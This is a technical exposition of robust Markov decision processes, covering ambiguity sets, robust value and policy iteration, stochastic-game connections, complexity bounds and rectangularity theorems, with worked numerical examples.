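| Distance | One row | Update of all states | Ho and colleagues | Fastest commercial solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (known model) | S | A S² | – | – |
| Weighted L1 | S log S | A S² log S | 23 seconds | 1,081 seconds |
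| Weighted L2 | S² | A S³ | 161 seconds | 834 seconds |
| Kullback-Leibler | S log A | A S² log A | 160 seconds | 11,914 seconds |
| Burg entropy | S log A | A S² log A | 56 seconds | failed |

So for three of the four distances, sharing ambiguity between actions makes an update only logarithmic factors slower than the ordinary one. The running time of a general-purpose interior-point solver grows in practice like A³S³. For the weighted L1 case, Ho and colleagues give the homotopy method's running time as A S³ log S, a factor of S more than their own method's. *Partial Policy Iteration* itself states a bound with A² instead of A. On the problem in the table, the homotopy method took 379 seconds and Ho and colleagues' method took 23.

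The new method's speed advantage over commercial solvers is smaller for the whole update of a state than for a single row. With L1 distances, it was at least 240 times as fast on one row and 10 to 430 times as fast on the update. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to having also given the solvers a good formulation, in which the adversary already moves first. For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the update was 30 to 300 times as fast as with MOSEK. MOSEK also ran into numerical trouble on every artificial problem with 30 or more states and equally many actions, whereas the new method solved the largest, with 100 states and 100 actions, in about nine minutes.

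On small problems the older homotopy method is still the better choice for L1 distances. With 10 actions, it was three times as fast at 10 states, about equally fast at 20, and slower beyond that. It is also faster on the standard benchmark problems, some of which have far more states, probably because of their structure. In many of them each action leads to only a handful of states, while in the artificial problems each action can lead to 30% of the states.

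These algorithms also require the budget to be a sum over actions. Ho and colleagues point out that some state-rectangular sets do not have this form, such as ellipsoids that tie the errors of different actions together and models in which a few hidden factors determine all the rows of a state. The theorem on stationary policies still applies to such sets when they are closed and convex, but the step no longer splits into one small problem per action.

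## Robust value iteration and policy iteration

Robust value iteration starts from any list of values, such as all zeros, and applies the robust greedy step repeatedly. When the ambiguity set is rectangular, the values converge to v*, the list with Tv* = v*. This is the simplest way to solve the whole problem, but it is often slow.

### Errors that shrink by a factor γ

The values converge because the robust Bellman operator T is a contraction. As shown earlier, if two lists of values differ by at most d, applying T to both gives lists that differ by at most γd. Since T leaves v* unchanged, each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less.

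Suppose the manufacturer is unsure only of its advertising row, where the chance of reaching state 1 lies between 0.7 and 0.9. Robust value iteration starts from zeros and gives values of 6 and −3 after one round, 7.35 and −2.03 after two, 13.43 and 4.11 after ten, and 17.98 and 8.66 after fifty. The limits are 18.05 and 8.73. From the second round on, every greedy step chooses research without advertising, which is the best robust policy, but the values take 69 rounds to come within 0.01 of their limits.

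The agent doesn't know v*, so it judges its progress by how much the list changes each round. If the last round changed no entry by more than δ, the next round can change an entry by at most γδ, the one after that by at most γ²δ, and so on. The current list is therefore within γδ/(1 − γ) of v*, or 9δ when γ = 0.9.

A small error in the values can cost the agent much more than its own size. Suppose that v is within ε of v* in every state and that the agent adopts a policy π that is greedy for v. Write T_π for the map that scores π alone, so that (T_π v)(s) is the lowest one-step score of the mix π(s) over the plausible tables. T_π contracts by the same factor, and its fixed point v^π lists the worst-case returns of π. Since π is greedy for v, T_π v equals Tv, and therefore

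v* − v^π = (Tv* − Tv) + (T_π v − T_π v^π).

The first bracket is at most γε. Let G be the largest entry of v* − v^π. Then v and v^π differ by at most ε + G, so the second bracket is at most γ(ε + G). This gives G ≤ 2γε + γG, or

G ≤ 2εγ/(1 − γ).

When γ = 0.9, an agent that acts greedily on approximate values can lose up to 18 times the largest error in those values, and this bound is tight in general. Suppose that state A always gives reward 0, while in state B the agent can either move to A with reward 0 or stay with reward −1.8. Both states have an optimal value of 0. If the agent estimates the values as −1 for A and 1 for B, both errors have size 1. Moving then scores 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 and staying scores −1.8 + 0.9 × 1 = −0.9. The agent may break the tie by staying forever, for a total discounted reward of −18.

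An agent can stop iterating early and still have a valid guarantee if its values approach v* from below. Suppose Tv ≥ v in every state, which holds when every entry of v is the lowest reward divided by 1 − γ. The greedy policy π then has T_π v = Tv ≥ v. Because T_π preserves order, applying it repeatedly never lowers any value, so v^π ≥ Tv. The policy therefore guarantees at least the values in Tv, however far they are from v*.

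Value iteration is slow when γ is close to 1. Each extra digit of accuracy takes about 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, 229 at 0.99 and 2,301 at 0.999.

### The adversary's decision process

Policy iteration evaluates the current policy exactly instead of making many small corrections. In the ordinary problem, this means solving a set of linear equations. In the robust problem, the transition model is unknown, so the evaluation has to find the worst plausible model for that policy. Under rectangularity, this is an ordinary Markov decision process with the adversary as the agent.

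For a fixed policy π, the adversary faces its own decision process. Its action in state s is to choose a table from 𝒫(s), and its reward is the negative of the agent's expected reward. Because a choice at one state doesn't restrict the choice at another, this problem can be solved one state at a time, like an ordinary decision process. The adversary's best stationary policy is a transition model that is worst for the agent from every starting state. When 𝒫(s) is a polytope, the adversary needs to consider only its corners, since a linear function on a polytope always has a minimum at a corner.

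The adversary's Bellman equation is v = T_π v. Its solution v^π is a lower bound on the values of π under every plausible model, by the same argument as for v*. Combining the worst table for v^π in each state gives a plausible model under which the values of π are exactly v^π, so the bound is the worst case.

The adversary can use policy iteration too. Suppose the manufacturer allows a margin of 0.1 on all four rows of its table and wants to evaluate the policy of advertising and doing research. Under the estimated model, the values are 22.20 for state 1 and 12.31 for state 2. State 1 is worth more, so the adversary lowers the probability of moving to it by 0.1 from each state, which reduces the values to 13.30 and 3.41. State 1 is still worth more, so the adversary's choice stays the same and the iteration stops.

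Exact evaluation also determines which worst-case model to use for the next greedy step. The equation v = T_π v must hold even in states that the policy never visits, so in the fork example the fork gets its worst value of −9, and the agent keeps the safe income.

### Why worst-case values never fall

Robust policy iteration starts with any policy and repeats two steps:

1. Find the worst-case values v^π of the current policy by solving the adversary's decision process.
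2. Take a robust greedy step from v^π to get the next policy π'.

The proof that π' is at least as good as π follows Howard's argument for a known model, with T_π' replacing the fixed transition table. The old policy π was a candidate in the greedy step, so T_π' v^π = Tv^π ≥ T_π v^π = v^π. Because T_π' preserves order, applying it repeatedly gives a nondecreasing sequence with limit v^π'. The argument still holds if the worst-case model changes from one policy to the next, since each application of T_π' minimizes over the transition tables again. The proof uses rectangularity only to identify the limit as the worst-case return of π'. Without rectangularity, the fixed point of T_π' can be lower than that return, so the comparison does not show that π' is at least as good on the true objective.

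With the margin of 0.1 on every row, policy iteration starts from the policy that never spends, which guarantees values of 6.59 and −3.30 in the two states. In the greedy step, advertising scores 7.26 and research −2.63, so the manufacturer switches to both. The new policy guarantees 13.30 and 3.41. A second greedy step changes nothing, so the process ends after two evaluations.

A greedy step from v^π gives Tv^π, and the new policy's value v^π' is at least that large, so each round multiplies the largest gap to v* by at most γ. Robust policy iteration therefore never takes more rounds than value iteration started from the same values. When each action has its own separate ambiguity, it also reaches an optimal policy in finitely many rounds, because there are finitely many deterministic policies and the values rise until the policy is optimal.

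When the actions of a state share their ambiguity, the process may never end. In Grand-Clément's example with the irrational probability √3 − 1, an agent that tosses a fair coin guarantees 2/3. The later rounds look like this:

| Round | Probability of the first action | Worst-case return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.6667 |
| 1 | 5/7 | 0.8333 |
| 2 | 19/26 | 0.8444 |
| 3 | 71/97 | 0.8452 |
| Limit | √3 − 1 | 0.8453 |

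Each round solves linear equations with rational numbers, so it produces only rational probabilities, none of which is optimal. This hardly matters in practice because the error here falls by a factor of about 14 per round, although γ = 1/2 guarantees only a factor of 2.

### A shortcut that runs in circles

The robust greedy step produces both a new policy and the adversary's reply to it. One method evaluates this pair by solving a single set of linear equations, then uses the resulting values for the next greedy step. This avoids solving the adversary's decision process. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed the method for stochastic games in 1969, but in the late 1970s Jan van der Wal found a small game on which it never converges.

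An example adapted from van der Wal's has a start state, a final state that gives no further reward, and a discount factor of γ = 3/4. The safe action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent in the start state. The risky action gives a reward of 3 if the agent stays and 7.5 if it moves to the final state, and the probability of staying can be anywhere from 1/3 to 1. Let u be the estimated value of the start state.

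- With u = 0, staying is worth 3 and leaving 7.5, so the adversary keeps the agent in place. The risky action scores 3 and the safe one 1, so the agent chooses the risky action. If the agent never leaves, it earns 3/(1 − 3/4) = 12.
- With u = 12, staying is worth 3 + 9 = 12, so the adversary now makes leaving as likely as possible. The risky action scores 12/3 + 7.5 × 2/3 = 9, and the safe one scores 1 + 9 = 10. The agent chooses the safe action, which earns 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4.
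- With u = 4, staying is worth 6, so the adversary again keeps the agent in place. The risky action scores 6 and the safe one 4. The agent chooses the risky action, and the pair again has the value 12.

The values then alternate between 12 and 4 forever. The 12 is wrong because it comes from a model that was the worst reply to u = 0 but is the best plausible model for an agent that keeps taking the risky action. Exact evaluation lets the adversary choose its model again. If the chance of staying is 1/3, the risky policy's value satisfies u = 6 + u/4, so its true worst case is u = 8. The risky action then scores 8 and the safe action 7, so robust policy iteration stops with the right policy.

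The shortcut is Newton's method, which solves an equation by following its tangent, applied to T(u) − u = 0. T(u) is 3 + 3u/4 up to u = 6, then 6 + u/4 up to u = 10, and 1 + 3u/4 beyond that. Freezing the policy and the model replaces this bent line with the straight piece at the current u. With a known model, T is a maximum of straight lines and can only bend upwards, so Newton's method is safe. The adversary's minimum adds downward bends, and when the solution lies between a downward bend and an upward one, the method can overshoot it back and forth.

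Taking half a step from 4 towards 12 would land exactly on 8. Filar and Tolwinski (1991) built a method on this idea that shortens the step when a full one makes things worse. Their proof that it always works is wrong, because Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) found that it can also loop forever, even in small games. Their replacement, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, always reaches a solution and was several orders of magnitude faster than other methods with that guarantee.

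*Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes* reports, citing Anne Condon's 1993 work, that several other natural variants of robust policy iteration loop on some inputs. It also questions whether the method in Satia and Lave's original 1973 paper converges.

### Evaluating a policy only roughly

Exact evaluation avoids the loops, but solving the adversary's whole decision process in every round takes a lot of computation. With polyhedral sets, this usually means solving one large linear program per round, which is practical only for small problems. A rough evaluation is enough, as long as the adversary can revise its choice during the evaluation.

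Kaufman and Schaefer's robust modified policy iteration, published in 2013, takes a robust greedy step and then applies T_π a few times to the current values. In the looping example, the greedy step at u = 4 chooses the risky action. Applying T_π four times then gives 6, 7.5, 7.875 and 7.97, which approach the correct value, 8. Once the value passes 6, the adversary switches from keeping the agent to letting it leave, a correction that the shortcut omits.

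These extra passes take little computation because they involve only the actions that the policy takes. With 200 states, 200 actions and separate ambiguity for each action, a robust greedy step solves 40,000 small problems, while a pass for a fixed deterministic policy solves 200. So 200 passes take as much computation as one greedy step, and at γ = 0.99 they shrink the evaluation error by a factor of about 7.5.

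Kaufman and Schaefer's method covers state-action-rectangular sets. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann's partial policy iteration also covers state-rectangular sets, where the best policy may have to randomise, and it leaves the choice of evaluation method open. For example, the agent can run ordinary policy iteration on the adversary's decision process, or hold the adversary's transition tables fixed for several rounds of plain averaging before looking for worse ones. Holding the tables fixed is safe here because the agent's policy does not change until the evaluation is accurate enough. Until then, only the adversary is optimising, and Newton's method cannot loop in an ordinary decision process.

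Early policy evaluations can stop at a rough answer because the agent will soon abandon the policy, but later ones must be more precise. If each round multiplies the tolerance by a factor smaller than γ, the evaluation errors die out faster than the gap to v*, and the whole method still converges at rate γ. *Partial Policy Iteration* reports that the method was several orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration in experiments with L1 sets. Part of that speedup comes from the fast single-step algorithms that the same paper introduced, so changing the iteration scheme alone would achieve less.

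### Two players taking turns

The minimum can be read literally as an adversary's move in a turn-based stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley introduced a more general form of these games in 1953. In the turn-based form, one player controls some states, an opponent controls others, and chance decides some of the moves. One player maximises the discounted total of rewards and the other minimises it.

A state-action-rectangular problem can be turned into such a game by adding a state (s,a) for each state s and action a. The agent controls the original states, and taking action a in s moves the game to (s,a). There the adversary picks a corner of 𝒫(s,a), and the next state is drawn from that distribution. Each step of the original problem takes two moves in the game, so each move is discounted by √γ and the rewards are rescaled to match.

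The reverse translation is simpler. Each state that the opponent controls becomes a state where the agent has a single action, and the ambiguity set contains the rows that the opponent could choose and their weighted averages. For example, if the opponent can move to any of three states with certainty, the set contains every distribution over those three, which is an interval set with limits 0 and 1 on each probability. Even interval sets can therefore express every turn-based game, as Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*.

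The first translation can make the game much larger than necessary. Suppose a row has 20 equally likely next states and a margin of 0.01 on each probability. Each corner of this set raises ten probabilities by 0.01 and lowers the other ten by 0.01, so the game has 184,756 moves at that one state, one for each corner. The sorting method for interval sets finds the worst corner without listing them.

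State-rectangular problems correspond to games in which both players move at the same time. Shapley's original games were of this kind, and the example with √3 shows why they are harder to solve exactly.

### The number of rounds at a fixed discount factor

Policy iteration could in principle visit every deterministic policy, but Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that it visits far fewer in turn-based games with a fixed discount factor. Their method, strategy iteration, is the game version of robust policy iteration. It is *strongly* polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic operations is at most a polynomial in the size of the game, no matter how many digits the rewards and probabilities have. Yinyu Ye had proved the same for ordinary decision processes.

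A short version of the argument works for any state-action-rectangular set. Define the shortfall of an action in state s as v*(s) minus the action's worst-case score when the next states are worth v*. Optimal actions have a shortfall of zero. Two facts connect the shortfalls to the gap between v* and v^π:

- If π takes an action in state s, the gap at s is at least the action's shortfall, because v^π is never above v*.
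- If G is the largest gap, some action that π takes has a shortfall of at least (1 − γ)G, since G is at most the largest shortfall plus γG.

Each round multiplies the largest gap by at most γ, so after 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 the gap is below 0.1 G, which is less than the shortfall of an action of the second kind. By the first fact, no later policy can take that action in that state. Every 22 rounds therefore permanently rule out at least one more state-action pair, until the policy is optimal. With 20 states and five actions, at most 80 pairs can drop out before one action per state remains, so policy iteration ends within 1,760 rounds, compared with 95 trillion deterministic policies. In practice a few rounds are usually enough, but the bound holds for the worst input.

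Policy iteration's running time also depends on how long it takes to evaluate each policy. Asadi (2026), in *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with L_p Uncertainty Sets*, proves that policy iteration is strongly polynomial for any compact set, given exact policy evaluations. Exact evaluation takes strongly polynomial time for L1 and L∞ sets, and Asadi also proves hardness results for some other L_p distances. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, extend the strongly polynomial results to weighted L1, general interval and Wasserstein sets (which measure how far probability must move between states). They also encode a fixed number of policy-iteration rounds in one linear program that returns the robust values and all optimal stationary policies, but its size is polynomial only when γ is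 fixed.

Pérez explained in April 2026 that robust policy iteration for general polytopes took polynomial time at a fixed γ but was not strongly polynomial, because each evaluation solved a linear program and the running time of every known method for doing so grew with the number of digits in the data. On 24 November, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. Together with the bound on the number of rounds, the algorithm makes robust policy iteration strongly polynomial for every polytope at a fixed γ.

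### When the discount factor is part of the input

These bounds grow with 1/(1 − γ). A discount factor of 0.999999999999 takes only a few characters to write down, but value iteration then needs about 2.3 trillion rounds for each digit of accuracy. So an algorithm that is polynomial for each fixed γ can take exponential time when γ is part of the input. For a known model, linear programming avoids this problem. Whether the robust problem and turn-based games can be solved in polynomial time stayed open for decades. In July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm for 2-player turn-based games* (2026) was still improving on subexponential bounds, which grow more slowly than exponential ones but much faster than any polynomial.

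Much faster methods appeared in autumn 2026. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list of results as of 7 October, includes quasipolynomial algorithms for several kinds of stochastic game. Quasipolynomial time is only slightly worse than polynomial, with an exponent that grows like a power of the logarithm of the input size. At about the same time, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gave a quasipolynomial method for every map that contracts the largest difference between two lists. The robust Bellman operator T is such a map, so the method applies directly and only needs to compute T. Instead of following the iterates, it keeps a box that contains the fixed point and cuts an eighth off every side in each round. The hard part is deciding which end of each side is safe to cut. With d states and accuracy ε, the time grows like log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) raised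 to a constant times log² d, so a γ close to 1 slows the method much less than it slows value iteration.

On 28 November, Kalai (2026) reported in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, where the players take turns. By the translation above, this algorithm solves state-action-rectangular problems in polynomial time for any γ when the input lists the plausible rows or the corners of their sets. If the sets are described by inequalities, the list of corners may be exponentially long, so the result does not automatically apply.

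In the same month, *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) gave an algorithm for games with a fixed number k of positions where chance decides the next position. The algorithm is strongly polynomial whatever the discount factor, but the number of operations can grow like the size of the game raised to a multiple of 2^k. It suits problems where nearly every transition is certain once the agent and the adversary have chosen. In the manufacturer's problem every row is random, so k would grow with the number of rows.

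The table gives the running times that these results guarantee.

| Ambiguity set | γ fixed | γ part of the input |
|---|---|---|
| One known model | strongly polynomial | strongly polynomial |
| State-action-rectangular, rows or corners listed | strongly polynomial | polynomial |
| State-action-rectangular polytopes given by inequalities | strongly polynomial | quasipolynomial, approximate values |
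| State-rectangular polytopes given by inequalities | polynomial, approximate values | quasipolynomial, approximate values |

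## Which ambiguity sets allow a state-by-state solution

All the fast methods so far need a rectangular ambiguity set, and recent theorems largely rule out less restrictive conditions. A state-by-state calculation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards only if the set is rectangular, apart from extra models that never affect a minimum.

### The operator depends only on the hull

A set is state-rectangular if, for any two of its models, it also contains every model built by copying each state's table from one or the other. The example with states A and B fails this test because no model in its set combines p = 1 in A with p = 0 in B. If we plot p in A against p in B, the ambiguity set is the diagonal of a square, and its rectangular hull, which contains all the combinations, is the whole square.

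An ambiguity set and its hull have the same robust Bellman operator T, because the minimum at a state depends only on that state's table, and the set and its hull contain the same tables for each state. The same is true of T_π, the operator that evaluates a fixed policy π. Since the hull is rectangular, the fixed point of T_π is the worst-case return of π over the hull, as *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves for any ambiguity set. The hull contains the set, so this value is a lower bound on the worst-case return over the set, and it can be strictly lower.

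In the example, the policy that takes the first action in A and mixes evenly in B earns 1/4 from a random start under every p. The operator uses p = 1 in A, where the policy scores 0, and p = 0 in B, where it scores −1/2. The average is −1/4, which the policy does not earn under any model in the set. T_π converges to its fixed point for any ambiguity set, so the calculation does not reveal the mistake.

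### One model for every minimum

The fixed point is correct if a single model in the set attains the minimum at every state. To state this as a property of the set alone, give each state s its own linear objective,

Σ P(s,a,s') U(s,a,s'),

where the sum runs over actions a and next states s', and the numbers U can be anything. The set has the simultaneous solvability property if, for every choice of U, one of its models minimises the objectives of all the states at once.

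This property is enough for evaluating a policy π. Let v be the fixed point of T_π and set U(s,a,s') = π(s,a) [r(s,a,s') + γ v(s')]. A single model in the set then attains the minimum in every state, so v solves the ordinary Bellman equation for that model and is the true value of π under it. Since v is also a lower bound on the value of π under every plausible model, it is the worst-case value.

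The property is also necessary. Let γ = 0, let the rewards be U, and suppose the policy chooses actions uniformly at random from a uniformly random starting state. The fixed point then gives the average of the states' separate minima. If this is the true worst-case return, some model in the set attains it. No state's score can be below its own minimum, so this model must attain the minimum in every state.

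The same argument works for any discount factor, not only γ = 0, which reduces the problem to one step. Let m(s) be the lowest average score in state s, and use the rewards U(s,a,s') − γ m(s'). The discounted later values cancel the subtracted term, so m is the fixed point. Therefore, for every discount factor, a set without the property gives a wrong answer for some rewards.

With two states and one action, a model is a point (p,q), where p and q are the chances of moving to state 1 from states 1 and 2. The worst case for state 1 is at one end of the range of p, and the worst case for state 2 is at one end of the range of q. All four combinations can occur, so a state-by-state solution requires the set to contain all four corners of the smallest upright rectangle around it. A diagonal contains only two of these corners, and a disc contains none.

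The set can also contain other points. One example is the four corners of the unit square together with its centre, (1/2, 1/2). This set is not rectangular, because splicing (0,0) with the centre gives (0, 1/2), which is missing. But every linear objective attains its minimum over the set at a corner, so state-by-state evaluation is still correct. This works because the convex hull of the five points, which contains all their weighted averages, is the full square.

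### The equivalences

The following table lists properties and the exact condition under which each holds for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions, assuming the ambiguity set is closed.

| Property | Exact condition |
|---|---|
| T_π gives the worst-case return of every stationary policy π | The convex hull of the set is state-rectangular |
| The fixed point v* of T gives the best worst-case return over the convex hull | The convex hull is state-rectangular |
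| Some policy is best from every start (for convex sets, at least two states and two actions) | The set is state-rectangular |
| Some deterministic policy is best from every start (at least two states and two actions) | The convex hull is state-action-rectangular |

For the first row, it remains to show that simultaneous solvability makes the convex hull rectangular. Suppose it does not, so that some splice M lies outside the hull. Let N be the point of the hull closest to M, and use the differences N − M as the numbers U. The sum of the states' objectives is then strictly lower at M than anywhere in the hull. But by simultaneous solvability, one model in the set minimises every state's objective, so its total is at most that of any splice, including M, which is a contradiction.

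When the ambiguity set is the diagonal of the square, M can be the missing corner with p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B. The point on the diagonal closest to M is the centre, N. The objective is half of p in B minus half of p in A, which is 0 along the whole diagonal and −1/2 at M.

Grand-Clément and colleagues prove the result for convex sets differently. For each state, they choose a table that is the only minimiser of some linear objective. By simultaneous solvability, one model minimises all these objectives, and it must be the splice of the chosen tables because each minimiser is unique. The set therefore contains every such splice, and limits and averages of these splices fill the whole rectangular hull.

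The second row concerns the whole max-min problem, not the evaluation of one policy. The proof is similar, except that the equal mix of actions must also be the best policy. For any U, the lowest score of a mix is concave in the mix, so subtracting a suitable constant from each action's reward makes the equal mix optimal. These constants don't depend on the next state, so they don't affect which model is worst.

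This row refers to the convex hull because memory can help against a non-convex set. In the two-action example where p is either 0 or 1, the operator gives 2.37, which is correct for the convex hull, but an agent with memory can guarantee 4.29 against the two models. Assuming rectangularity, Wang and colleagues find that the robust Bellman equation does not require convexity whenever the agent acts on no more information than the adversary does, as when a stationary policy faces a fixed model.

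Convexity does not matter in the state-action version, where one model must minimise a separate objective for every state-action pair.

Grand-Clément and colleagues require the operator to evaluate every stationary policy correctly, the condition in the first row, and show that this also solves much of the second problem. If evaluation is correct on a closed set, the policy that attains the scores in Tv* is the best stationary policy from every starting state. If the set is also convex, no policy with memory does better. The difficulty of robust policy improvement therefore lies mainly in the inner minimum, which is consistent with the hardness proofs.

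### When one policy is best from every start

The condition in the third row is much weaker than having a Bellman equation. It requires only that, for each table of rewards, some policy is best from every start, and that policy may use memory. The theorem needs at least two actions, because with one action the only policy is trivially best. By the theorem, for every closed convex set that is not state-rectangular, there are rewards for which no policy is best from every start, as in the example with states A and B.

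For the proof, suppose that the set is convex but not state-rectangular, and let γ be 0. Simultaneous solvability fails, so for some U the worst model for a random start, P*, is not the worst model for an agent that starts in a certain state s. Call the worst model for that start P'. Small adjustments to U ensure that

- P* is the only worst model for the random start, and P' gives the only worst table in state s;
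- the scores of the actions in s under P* are not proportional to their scores under P'.

Dividing each U(s,a,s') by π(s,a), the probability that a policy π takes action a in s, gives rewards that depend on π. We want a π that is optimal from every starting state for its own rewards. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a policy exists if the third row's property holds, and one can show that this policy takes every action with positive probability.

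A policy whose worst-case model is unique can be optimal only if it is a best reply to that model. So in state s, π must be a best reply to both P* and P'. A mix that uses every action is a best reply only if all the actions give the same reward. Each reward is a score divided by π(s,a), so under each model the scores must be proportional to π(s,a). The scores under the two models must then be proportional to each other, which contradicts the choice of U.

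For the last row, suppose that some policy without randomisation is always best from every start. The argument above, which uses only γ = 0, shows that the convex hull is state-rectangular. If it is not state-action-rectangular, then for some U there is a state where no model minimises the objectives of all the actions at once. After the rewards are shifted so that each action's worst score is 0, any policy that always takes one action in that state guarantees 0. Since no model brings all the actions down to 0 together, an equal mix guarantees more, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning explains why only a mix protects the agent in the two-action example.

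### Rewards that ignore the next state

These theorems require the method to work for every table of rewards, so it can still work for a particular problem when the set fails the test.

Suppose the manufacturer is unsure only about general demand, which may shift the chance of reaching state 1 up or down by as much as 0.1, with the same shift in all four rows. The set is not rectangular, because the two states share the unknown. But state 1 is worth more than state 2 under every policy, so low demand is the worst case in both states. The model with all four chances lowered by 0.1 is in the set, so the state-by-state answer is exact. Advertising and doing research guarantees 13.30 from state 1, the same as with independent margins.

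This holds for any rewards, not only the manufacturer's, as long as the reward for an action doesn't depend on the next state. The next state then matters only through its value. One of the two states has the higher value, and in every row the worst demand is the extreme that makes that state less likely.

A reward that depends on the next state can break this agreement. Suppose the manufacturer always advertises and does research, and has insurance that pays 15 whenever business falls from state 1 to state 2. The state-by-state calculation gives 42.05 from state 1 and 27.67 from state 2, a difference of 14.38. A fall pays 15 immediately and reduces later value by only 0.9 × 14.38 = 12.95, so high demand is worst in state 1. Low demand is worst in state 2, which has no insurance, so no single level of demand is worst in both states. The true worst-case returns are 44.62 from state 1, when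 demand is high, and 30.11 from state 2, when it is low.

The manufacturer could remove the dependence on the next state by treating "state 2 with a payout due" as a third state and attaching the payout to it. The problem would remain, though, because the rows for states 1 and 2 would then lead to different states, so the same level of demand could be the worst for one row and the best for the other.

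Grand-Clément and colleagues work out the exact condition for rewards that ignore the next state. For every policy π and every list of values v, one model must minimise

Σ π(s,a) P(s,a,s') v(s')

in all states s at once, where the sum runs over a and s'. All the states now share the same v, whereas the full property allows each state its own objective. Several kinds of non-rectangular set meet this weaker condition, including some in which a few common factors determine all the rows. For such sets, however, every stationary policy has the same worst-case return as it has over the rectangular hull.

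Other sets don't allow a state-by-state solution even with these simpler rewards. In one of their examples, an agent at state a moves to state b with probability p and otherwise to a safe state, where the reward is 1/2 at every step. At b, the first action leads to a bad state, where the reward is −1 at every step, with probability p and otherwise to a good state, where it is 1. The second action swaps these probabilities. The same p, which can be anything from 0 to 1, applies at both a and b, and γ is 1/4.

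- An agent that starts at b should mix its two actions evenly, which guarantees 0.
- An agent that starts at a should always take the second action at b, which guarantees 7/96, or about 0.073. A high p is then partly its own remedy, because it makes a visit to b more likely but also makes the second action succeed.

Each start has an optimal stationary policy, but no stationary policy is optimal for both. An agent that remembers where it started can use the right mix at b for either start. The state-by-state calculation gives a value of 0 for both starts, because it uses p = 1 at a but doesn't let the agent benefit from p = 1 at b.

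### Other objectives

An optimistic agent judges a policy by the best plausible model. The condition for evaluating a policy correctly is the same for this agent, because reversing the signs of the rewards turns worst-case evaluation into best-case evaluation. The theorem about deterministic policies does not carry over, because an optimistic agent in effect picks the model along with the policy and so never gains by randomising, even when the actions of a state share their ambiguity. Grand-Clément and colleagues also extend their results to problems with a fixed number of steps by using a separate copy of the states for each step. They leave the case of long-run average reward open.

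An agent can instead treat the unknown model as random and judge a policy by a risk measure of its return. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* determines exactly which risk measures work with dynamic programming, among those that depend only on the probability distribution of the return.

These results concern only dynamic programming, so they don't show that non-rectangular problems are intractable. The linear program for uncertain rewards, for example, solved a problem with linked states without dynamic programming. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that searching for new sets that suit dynamic programming in general is hopeless, and recommend looking instead for sets that some other efficient method can handle.

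## What assuming independence costs

Only rectangular sets allow a state-by-state solution for every table of rewards, so a modeller whose errors are linked often replaces the true ambiguity set with its rectangular hull. The hull's guarantees are valid, but it also contains implausible models, and protecting against them can greatly reduce the agent's reward.

### Errors that could not occur together

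In the example with states A and B, the best policy guarantees 1/4 from a random start because it sometimes takes the second action in B, which protects against a high p. If each state has its own unknown, that protection never helps in the worst case, and the best policy takes the first action in both states and guarantees 0.

That policy is also riskier under the models that can occur. Its return ranges from 0 to 1/2 as p varies, while the insured policy always earns 1/4. Assuming independence was meant to make the agent more cautious, but it led the agent to give up the insured policy.

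Treating the actions of one state as independent can weaken the guarantee even more. In the two-state example with γ = 1/2, the agent leaves the start with probability p under one action and 1 − p under the other, and the best mix guarantees about 0.85. If each action has its own unknown probability of leaving, the adversary sets both to zero and the agent never leaves. Every policy then guarantees 0, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer one to another. A solver may return the policy that always takes the first action, which guarantees 0 even when the actions share p.

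Wang and colleagues give the example of a shop that orders stock without knowing demand. If each action has its own uncertainty set, the adversary can make demand low whenever the order is large and high whenever it is small, although customers don't know what the shop has ordered. Suppose a crate of ten perishable items costs 10 and sells for 30, and the shop loses 1 in goodwill for each customer it turns away. Demand is either 0 or 10. An adversary that sees the order can make the shop lose 10 whether it orders a crate or nothing. If the probability of high demand must be the same for both orders, the shop can limit its expected loss to 2.5 by ordering a crate with probability 1/4.

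Assuming independence can also leave the guarantee unchanged. When a common shift in demand moved all four of the manufacturer's rows, the guarantee was 13.30 with or without the link. The modeller often can't tell in advance whether the assumption will weaken the guarantee, because measuring the loss exactly requires solving the linked problem.

### When the adversary chooses

Whether the hull is too cautious also depends on whether the unknown probabilities can change over time. The objective so far uses the same model at every step. Grand-Clément also considers an adversary that picks a new model from the ambiguity set at each step, and shows that the outcome depends on what the adversary has observed before it chooses.

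If the adversary sees the current state before choosing a model, constraints linking different states no longer limit it, because only the current state's table matters at that step and it can pick a different model for the next one. The most any policy can guarantee is then v*, the fixed point of the robust Bellman operator, and a stationary policy achieves it. This holds for every closed ambiguity set, linked or not. If the adversary also sees the agent's action, the agent faces the larger hull in which every action has its own unknown. In the example with states A and B, an adversary that learns the starting state before picking p holds the agent to 0, while one that must pick p before the coin toss leaves it 1/4. Assuming independence therefore amounts in effect to assuming that the unknown probabilities can change in response to the agent's current state.

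An adversary can gain from changing the model over time even if it chooses before seeing the state. Suppose there are two states and a single action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state. One model always sends the agent to state 1 and the other always sends it to state 2. The set contains all weighted averages of the two. By alternating between the two models, the adversary can make the agent move at every step and earn nothing. Any fixed model sometimes leaves the agent in place. At γ = 0.9, the worst fixed model sends it to state 1 about 47% of the time, and the return is 4.99.

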